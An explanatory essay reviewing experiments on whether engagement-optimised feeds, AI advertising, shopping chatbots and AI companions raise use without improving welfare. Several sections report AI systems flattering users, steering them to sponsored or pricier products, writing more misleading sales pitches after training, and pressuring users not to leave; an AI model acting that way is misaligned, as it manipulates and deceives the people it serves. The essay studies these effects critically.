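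These amounts warrant caution. A student may agree to pay for a collective break because she thinks her classmates waste their time, rather than because their use harms her. Many people would enjoy a shared four-week experiment but dislike losing the app for good. Students also live unusually close together, so an app that everyone around them uses may matter more to them than to a 50-year-old with scattered friends. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the $59 and the $28 hard to add together. These caveats don't easily explain why so many users would pay anything to be without an app they use every day.

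The argument matters for algorithms because a more engaging feed keeps more of a student's friends on the app. She would then ask for more money to leave without them, even if she enjoys the feed no more than before. Researchers who ask people how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts, as in the Facebook advertising experiment, would count that increase as a gain in welfare. A holdout group without the more engaging feed wouldn't reveal the problem either, because her friends would spend less time with her offline whichever feed she had.

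### What can a few weeks miss?

Some effects may not appear within a month, such as harm that builds up slowly or the benefits of a hobby that someone discovers through her feed. The algorithm can also change during an experiment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest.

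Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted several weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had previously shown some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When these people watched the reminders, their viewing data showed an interest in celebrities, and the system began recommending more celebrity videos. A test that stopped when the campaign ended would have missed the lasting effect. The extra viewing could mean that people got videos they liked better or that they lost more sleep.

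People who make content also adapt to the feed. If an engagement-based feed rewards anger, writers may learn to produce more angry posts, which then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't capture this. It may therefore understate engagement ranking's effect on Twitter, since the chronological posts came from a network that the algorithm had influenced for years.

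Switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects, either. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted people's political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving the other way had no comparable effect. One reason is that people had started following accounts the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was switched off. Experiments that remove an algorithm from long-standing users can therefore find little effect even if it changed them substantially when they joined. To measure that change, researchers would have to keep some new users on a chronological feed from their first day.

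## What do experiments on AI in shopping and advertising show?

Products in a shop have prices, unlike posts in a feed, so researchers can compare the effect of an advertisement with the effect of a discount. For example, in 2003, long before generative AI, a South African lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former customers and randomly varied both the interest rate and the content of the letter.

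### How much can a photograph move demand?

In *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues studied loan offers sent by letter. The monthly interest rates ranged from 3.25% to 11.75% and averaged 7.9%. About 8.5% of recipients applied for a loan. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point raised this share by 0.3 points. Three changes to the letter each raised it by 0.6 or 0.7 points: showing a photograph of an attractive woman instead of a man, giving one example of a loan instead of four, and not suggesting a use for the money. Each change therefore had about the same effect as cutting the monthly rate by two percentage points, or a quarter of the average rate. On a four-month loan of 1,000 rand (about $150), such a cut would have saved the borrower 80 rand.

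Comparing these effects to a large discount makes them sound bigger than they were, because these customers responded weakly to price. Cutting the price by a quarter raised applications only from about 8.5% to 9.1%. The experiment was also too small to detect effects much below this size, so the three it did detect are probably overestimates.

Information doesn't easily explain the effects. The customers had borrowed from this lender four times on average, most recently within the past two years, and they could learn little about its loans from a photograph. Prestige is also an unlikely explanation, since people mostly used the money for necessities. Bertrand and colleagues think persuasion is the best explanation, though they can't rule out the others. Giving one example instead of four may have helped people who already wanted a loan get round to applying.

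They found no sign that the content attracted borrowers who were less able to repay, but this test was weak. Only about 7% of the borrowers who saw the woman's photograph would not have borrowed without it. If these people had defaulted at twice the usual rate of 12%, the group's default rate would have risen by about 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error of about two points. People can also repay a loan they regret, and the lender's standard loans cost most customers about 200% a year.

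The researchers chose most of the features based on earlier laboratory studies, but had only modest success predicting which would work. Matching the photograph to the customer's race had no detectable effect, nor did comparing the rate with a competitor's or mentioning a raffle for mobile phones. A firm that can test thousands of AI-written versions has less need to predict which ones will work.

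### Does generative AI sell by informing people?

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the retailer randomly gave some customers a version of its service that used generative AI and kept all prices the same. In one experiment, it randomised products instead of customers. The table shows the five experiments with detailed data. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

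| What the AI did | What it replaced or added to | Sales | Chance of a purchase | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% | +21.7% | (+2.1%) |
| Interpreted search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% | (−1.4%) |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, often short or missing | +2.1% | +1.3% | −3.9% |
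| Wrote phone notifications | About 2,000 human messages | (+1.6%) | +3.0% | −11.4% |
| Rewrote titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | (−4.5%) | (−2.3%) | No data |

Sales rose because more people bought something, while the amount each buyer spent did not change detectably. Customer ratings did not get detectably worse. Fang and colleagues estimate that the first four uses together increase spending by about $5 a year per consumer. They call this "incremental value", but the extra spending does not necessarily make buyers better off.

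The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no help, but by only 3.7% compared with human agents, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from answering customers' questions, whether a person or a chatbot answers them. A customer who asks whether a coat is waterproof probably wants that information, so the chatbot seems to raise sales more by informing customers than by persuading them.

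The results for product descriptions support the same conclusion. Among products with English descriptions, the AI text raised sales by 6.5% where the original had fewer than 50 words, and by almost nothing where it was longer. This suggests that polished writing alone is not enough to sell a product, since the AI text should otherwise have helped in both cases. However, the difference between the two groups was only borderline significant, and the longer descriptions may already have been persuasive.

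Other results are harder to interpret. New and infrequent customers responded most, either because they knew least about the products or because they were easiest to sway. The advertising titles did worst, perhaps because the model removed popular phrases such as "New Arrival", which it deleted from the title of a pair of sunglasses. That phrase gives buyers very little information, but a model trained on clicks might well put it back. Fang and colleagues say that their data cannot separate information from persuasion.

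In one of the two remaining experiments, an AI agent helped sellers contest claims from customers who had asked their banks to reverse a payment. The retailer's own analysts estimate that the agent raised the sellers' success rate by 15%. Winning more disputes is good for honest sellers facing false claims but bad for customers with genuine ones, and the sellers' success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In the other experiment, live translation raised customers' reported satisfaction with the help they received by 5.2%.

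### What do the return rates rule out?

The extra buyers brought in by the AI product descriptions could have been much less happy with their purchases than other buyers without a detectable rise in returns, because they made up only about 1.3% of all buyers. If they had returned their orders three times as often as everyone else, the overall return rate would have risen by 2.5%, which is within the 2.8% margin of error.

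The return rate fell by 3.9%. The extra buyers can't explain all of this, because even if none of them had returned anything, the rate would have fallen by only about 1.3%. Most of the benefit probably went to people who would have bought something anyway, perhaps because better descriptions helped them avoid unsuitable products.

The chatbot experiment is a better test because about 18% of the buyers in the chatbot group would not have bought without the chatbot. If the chatbot did not affect returns by the other buyers, the data are consistent with these extra buyers having a return rate between about half and about 1.8 times that of the others. So the chatbot probably did not cause a large number of bad purchases, but it could have caused a fair number of mildly disappointing ones.

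The 11.4% fall in returns for phone notifications is suspiciously large. Only about 40% of the people in that group received AI-written messages, so returns among them would have had to fall by about 28% to produce the overall drop. Better wording alone seems unlikely to do that. The messages may have led people to buy different kinds of products, or chance may have exaggerated the effect.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that returns may understate dissatisfaction. This is especially likely for cheap goods, and buyers in the description experiment spent only about $12 on average. The researchers also had no data on repeat purchases.

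### What happens when a chatbot promotes a product?

In those experiments, nobody had told the AI to favour one product over another. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when someone does. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a free e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored.

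After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books first | 22.4% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
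| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that promoted them but hid its intent | 40.7% | about −5 points |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers had told it to promote certain books, in which case it nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, compared with search. The labels and warning reduced this share by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias.

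The promotion changed which book people chose but not how many they took, since everyone chose one. It also did not measurably raise what people would give up for a book. Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers had expected the chatbots to raise this share. In a real shop, the publisher of a sponsored book would sell far more copies, but mostly by taking sales from other publishers. If all publishers paid for the same service, much of the effect would presumably cancel out, as it did for many of the brands that Lambin studied.

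Books were sponsored at random, so sponsorship gave readers no information about which book would suit them. Compared with search, promotion moved almost four in ten people to a book they would not otherwise have chosen. A few may have found something they liked better. On average, though, the books people chose probably fit the preferences they had before the conversation less well, because the chatbot's goal was unrelated to what they wanted.

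Salvi and colleagues put more weight on people's willingness to keep their books, and argue that the chatbots created "genuine conviction". But they asked just after the sales pitch, so the answers reflect post-advertising tastes. A single offer of $1 can also miss large losses. Suppose five books are worth $6, $5, $4, $3 and $2 to a reader. Alone, she picks the $6 book. If a chatbot talks her into one at random, she gets a book worth $4 on average, an average loss of $2. Yet she refuses the dollar whichever book she gets, because each is worth more than $1 to her.

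The decline after the explanation is also hard to interpret. The five-point drop amounts to about one in seven of the people who had kept their books. But the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, so the promotion may account for only about two points. Some people may have given up the book because they were annoyed with the chatbot, not because they thought less of the book. The share fell just as much among people who had seen labels throughout, although the explanation should have told them less that was new. Many of them could not say afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, so perhaps they had not taken in the labels.

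A better measure would be how much people enjoyed the books, but the experiment can't provide it because participants never received them. Logistical problems arose after the data collection, so the researchers paid participants the price of their books instead. If the promoted books resembled the glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, readers would have been disappointed only after choosing them.

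The chatbots praised the sponsored books and were much more likely to add caveats or warnings when describing the other books, which they often covered in a flat sentence or two. The more they did this in a conversation, the more likely it was to end with the choice of a sponsored book. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that talking down the alternatives caused those choices. Still, a regulator who checked only what a chatbot said about the sponsored product could miss much of the steering.

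### Do people spend more when a chatbot advises them?

Participants in the book experiment could not overspend, because the books were free. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. People who used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini spent more than people who used ordinary search. Those who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards expensive products spent over €1 more on average. The chatbots tended to recommend established brands, while ordinary search gave more prominence to bestsellers.

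The more expensive clothes were rated no higher on Amazon, and Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving value. This is plausible, particularly for the version instructed to steer shoppers. But an Amazon rating is an average over many buyers, who may have judged a €9 shirt by lower standards than a €14 one. It also can't show whether the shirt suited the person who bought it. A more direct test would have been to ask participants a month later whether they would swap the more expensive shirt for the cheaper one plus the difference in price.

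### Do models trained to sell learn to mislead?

A model trained to sell products could learn to exaggerate even if nobody asks it to deceive customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Llama and Qwen. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronic products, and another language model, playing 20 customers, chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on its winning pitches. In a second version of the training, each model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

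El and Zou summarise the result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but their detailed results show that the two figures come from different versions of the training.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading pitches, before → after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | 5.7% |
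| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 39.6% |

The 6.3% gain in "sales" came with a 5.7% rise in misleading pitches, and the 14.0% rise in such pitches came with a 5.9% gain. No one bought anything, and each gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%.

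The relative increases also make small changes look large. The test used 1,024 products, so if the model wrote one pitch for each, a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% means the number of misleading pitches went from about 23 to about 27, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate did rise in all four cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so the concern is reasonable. But the evidence from the sales task is much weaker than the headline suggests.

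Misleading claims also explain very little of the trained models' success. Even if each of those three extra misleading pitches per thousand had gone from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, Llama's win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. Misleading pitches increased most in relative terms for Qwen, whose win rate hardly improved. The training evidently made Llama's pitches more attractive in some other way, perhaps by making them clearer or more enthusiastic.

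The extra appeal carried over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). They never received the products, so the experiment couldn't test whether the preferred pitches would have led to better purchases.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It compares AI-made advertisements with those made by human experts. In a study of 800 people, participants preferred the AI versions 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with advertisements that appealed to authority or to a product's popularity. Expert endorsement and popularity can be useful evidence of quality when they are real, but an advertisement can claim either without giving the buyer any way to check.

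### Do fewer clicks mean worse matches?

Advertisers often defend targeting by arguing that it shows people things they want. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in another part of the Facebook experiment that hid most advertisements from some users. They kept the number of advertisements the same but replaced each user's advertisements with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. Clicks on advertisements fell by 0.25 standard deviations, and after 19 weeks these users were spending 13% less time on Facebook. The researchers conclude that targeting improves the match between users and advertisements.

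The fall in clicks alone doesn't establish this. A runner may click on an advertisement for running shoes because she needs a pair, and someone who gambles too much may click on a betting advertisement because he finds it hard to resist. Targeting would raise clicks in both cases, and in Liu and colleagues' model, data helps sellers find both kinds of customer. "Match" could mean that the product suits the person or that the advertisement works on them.

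The fall in time spent is somewhat better evidence. If people use Facebook less when its advertisements are irrelevant, they may benefit from relevant ones. But relevant advertisements could also make Facebook harder to stop using, as in the models of moreish feeds.

If people valued targeting, they should have demanded less money to leave Facebook once targeting was removed. But neither removing targeting nor hiding advertisements changed the amount people wanted for a month away. This is evidence against a large benefit from targeting, but the experiment could have missed a small one, because it divided only 1,810 people among four groups and the amounts people ask for vary widely. As in the earlier study of Facebook without advertisements, this measure doesn't show whether people benefited from what they bought.

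### How far has advertising in chatbots spread?

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, the ads had reached 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is only about a dollar a year for each weekly user.

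ChatGPT shows advertisements only to people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Since September, OpenAI has also been testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers.

These figures show that advertisers want to reach people through ChatGPT, but they don't measure whether those people make worse purchases. An advertisement that appears next to an answer without affecting it resembles the neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which moved few people towards sponsored books. A sponsored agent that talks to customers for a business could be much more like the promotional chatbot. A label saying who paid for the agent might then not protect people much, since more than half of the participants who saw labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book.

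## Do AI assistants and companions become more wanted without doing more good?

Chatbots are also products, and companies train them partly on what users approve of. If users' approval after one conversation poorly predicts how they feel after a month, this training could produce chatbots that people keep using without benefiting much.

### Liking and wanting

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together. The clearest exception is addiction, where, on Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated use makes people want a drug more without making them enjoy it more. Wanting in this sense differs from a considered wish, since a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Wanting is closer to decision utility, and liking to experienced utility.

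Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies or short conversations. Suppose testers prefer a model that jokes and asks about their day. Their ratings record how they felt at first, not whether they will still enjoy its company by the twentieth conversation or miss it when it's gone. Heavy use later on wouldn't show that they still enjoyed it either, because people can keep using a chatbot, like a social media feed, after they stop enjoying it.

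### A month with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from spring 2025 in which 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

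The researchers varied the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions and show personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned people to one of five vector strengths, from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether people discussed their own lives or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

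The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly models' lead over cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
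| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

The friendly models' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19. People still found the friendly models more engaging on the last day. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold models would have caught up after about 12 more sessions. A developer who judged by the first conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of friendliness nearly threefold, but would still have picked the friendly models as more engaging.

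People found the models with friendliness set to +0.5 the most engaging and became most attached to them, while the friendliest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale, and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023.

The evidence on wanting is less direct. Participants were paid a fixed wage and a bonus for completing each week, so their coming back is weak evidence that they wanted to. The researchers relied mainly on the question about sadness. Sadness grew over the month, and faster with friendly models, but most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. People can also be sad when something they enjoyed ends, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

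A behavioural test gave mixed results. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them finish at once or stay to say goodbye to the model for no extra pay. Some 44% said goodbye. In the trial with a single session, the odds were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Friendly models did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because people with the coldest model said goodbye unexpectedly often. Nearly 16% of them felt more negative about the model afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

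Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed. The largest group, 45%, came to like their model more and also to feel sadder at the end of each week. Another 23% felt sadder but liked the model less, the pattern one would expect from dependence. Friendliness added about one case of this second pattern for every 23 people. People who discussed their own lives with a friendly model had one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold model. These counts include people whose ratings barely moved.

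### Did the month do people any good?

People with friendly models were in slightly better moods straight after their conversations, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, their emotional health was the same as that of people with cold models (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations better, which could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to make it unlikely that friendliness improved emotional health by even as much as six weeks off Facebook did. People who discussed their own lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed policy.

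However, these figures compare chatbots with other chatbots. To test whether talking to a chatbot daily was better than hardly talking to one at all, Kirk and colleagues had to make a non-randomized comparison between the two trials. A month of personal conversations made no detectable difference to emotional health. A month of policy conversations seemed to improve it by 0.09 standard deviations, but the printed confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake. The conclusion that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit is therefore well supported for friendliness but less so for chatbots in general.

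People might also respond differently to a companion they had chosen. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their impressions of it were becoming more like their impressions of their own companions, so a researcher's chatbot may be a reasonable stand-in for one.

### What flattering advice does

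Making the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. When Kirk and colleagues increased the steering from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than they used in the trials, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such flattery affects people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. Readers had judged the poster to be wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

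In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Some got a flattering version and others a disapproving one. Those who got the flattering version ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

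In this case, liking and wanting rose together. The possible harm was to people's judgement, and part of it would fall on someone else, such as a friend who never gets an apology. Even perfect data on how much users enjoyed their conversations would not measure that harm.

The amount of harm is unclear because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the disapproving version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who felt guiltier than they should have after talking to it. It is also not surprising that people prefer a flatterer to a chatbot that always finds fault. A neutral version would be hard to build because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The conflicts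 were also ambiguous, so nobody knows which participants owed someone an apology.

The other two experiments, with 1,605 people, partly deal with this last problem. Participants imagined themselves in the place of someone Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other party. Half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving one. This is better evidence that flattery misleads people, although the quarrels were imaginary. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much, so labelling replies as AI-written would probably not protect them.

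### What OpenAI concluded about its feedback

The flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a developer can end up rewarding flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's initial explanation, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's fuller account adds that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. The company promised to add one that did, and to hold back future models over concerns about their behaviour even when trials with users look good.

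Asking users later should help, but perhaps not much. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users still rated friendly models higher after 20 sessions. And someone who loses a friend after taking a chatbot's bad advice may never connect the two, and her long-term satisfaction score would then stay as high as before.

### Staying without enjoying it

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of each conversation. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional appeals or pressure, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

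De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of these companies earn more when people stay longer. But the audit can't show that anyone designed the replies to keep people from leaving. Some of the apps host user-created characters, and a model may have learned melodramatic goodbyes from fiction.

In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The researchers randomly chose the companion's reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

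| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

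Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral reply. But the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal and found that 75% of people had repeated that they were leaving. Many replied just to be polite. An app that counts messages would record these attempts to leave as engagement.

The hint about one more thing worked best, and the researchers tested it again on 1,160 people. It raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but not how much they expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation. This looks like wanting without liking on a very small scale, although the researchers asked about expected enjoyment, not how people felt after staying.

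An extra 82 seconds is trivial. If the trick worked on someone every day, she would lose about eight hours a year, but she would probably soon learn to ignore it. How people react to the different appeals matters more. They said they would leave an app whose replies were clingy or tried to restrain them, so a company has its own reasons to avoid such replies. The hint, which held people longest, did not significantly raise their intention to quit. The risk of losing customers may therefore discourage companies least from using the most effective appeal.

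### Do companions make people less lonely?

There is also evidence that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who knowingly talked to a chatbot and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person. It fell by 3.1 among those on YouTube, a change that was not statistically significant, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing.

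The study took place in 2023 with a model that is now very old, so current chatbots may be better company. About half of the 601 recruits failed a check, mostly because of a confusing question, which left only 37 to 58 people in each of these groups. The results were similar when the analysis included people who failed because of that question. The chatbot had a statistically significant effect and YouTube did not, but that alone doesn't show that the chatbot worked better. In a longer study, people who talked to a companion every day felt less lonely over a week.

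People also expected to feel lonelier after using the chatbot than they did, by about nine points on a scale that combined loneliness and lack of connection. If lonely people who have never tried a companion make the same mistake, their demand for one is too low, as demand for energy-saving light bulbs was before people saw the costs.

An AI companion may still do less good than a person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may explain some of the difference.

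### What happens when people stop using AI?

In the newest trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people face to face, and worked about as long as before. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not measurably change.

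About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done rather than for company. Zhao and colleagues think such use may replace small moments of contact, like asking a coworker how to word an email. In written comments, about 8% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

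This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Participants knew they had given up AI, and may have made an effort to fill the time or expected to feel better. If AI mainly replaces time with other people, the heaviest users should have benefited most, but the effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used it, though it was larger for those who had had an account for longer. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who valued it more than that. A small fall in loneliness also doesn't show that people were better off overall, since they had lost a tool that most of them used for practical tasks.

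### Can a companion relieve loneliness and also cause it?

The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The 15-minute experiment compared a conversation with sitting alone, Kirk and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with a cold one, and Zhao and colleagues compared life with AI to life without it. They also questioned participants at different times. People can feel better just after talking to a chatbot, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but be no better off at the end of the month.

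The effect on any one person probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. Suppose an evening alone is worth 2 to a woman, an evening with a companion chatbot 4, and an evening with a friend 8. She gains 2 when the chatbot replaces an evening alone and loses 4 when it replaces an evening with a friend. She is better off overall if she would have spent fewer than a third of her chatbot evenings with friends.

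*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people, as we would expect if the app often replaces friends. But people may also turn to a chatbot after their friends have drifted away. In that case, the app may be helping people whose low wellbeing makes it look harmful. A widower who gets one phone call a week probably gains from a companion, while a student who uses the app instead of talking to a flatmate may not.

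## What could bring demand and welfare back together?

A company could train its systems on a measure that tracks welfare more closely than clicks do, or give users more say in what the systems optimise for. Governments could tax overuse or advertising, and courts and regulators could penalise designs that exploit people. Platforms have already tried some changes to ranking, so there is some evidence on those.

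### Ranking by something other than engagement

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and adds evidence from public and leaked documents.

Some changes to recommendation systems have lowered engagement at first and raised it later. When YouTube gave less prominence to "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown within three months. Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment, removing some of the quality checks from a random group's feeds. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and a test that short would probably have favoured the version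 with more low-quality content in both cases.

Judging product changes by long-run retention can help users without costing the company money. But this works only for content that people eventually tire of. A feed that people return to out of habit, or because their friends are on it, would also have high retention, even if it didn't make them better off.

Platforms can also survey users about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing this. They train a model on the answers, use it to predict how other users would have answered, and add the prediction to the ranking formula. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook did this for political posts and cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham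 and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

The predictions capture little of what people would say about a post. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the actual answers for the tenth of posts ranked highest by prediction would average only about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

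Answers also depend on the wording. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" barely separates good posts from very good ones, because both easily qualify. A company can also try out questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers support a change it already wanted to make. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may have been a sensible goal, but choosing the question this way meant the survey was not an independent check on what users wanted.

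Buttons for hiding or disliking a post provide another signal. When Facebook used predicted dislikes in its ranking, the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But people rarely press these buttons, and some press them to bury their opponents' posts. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's reports count. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the company picks whom to ask.

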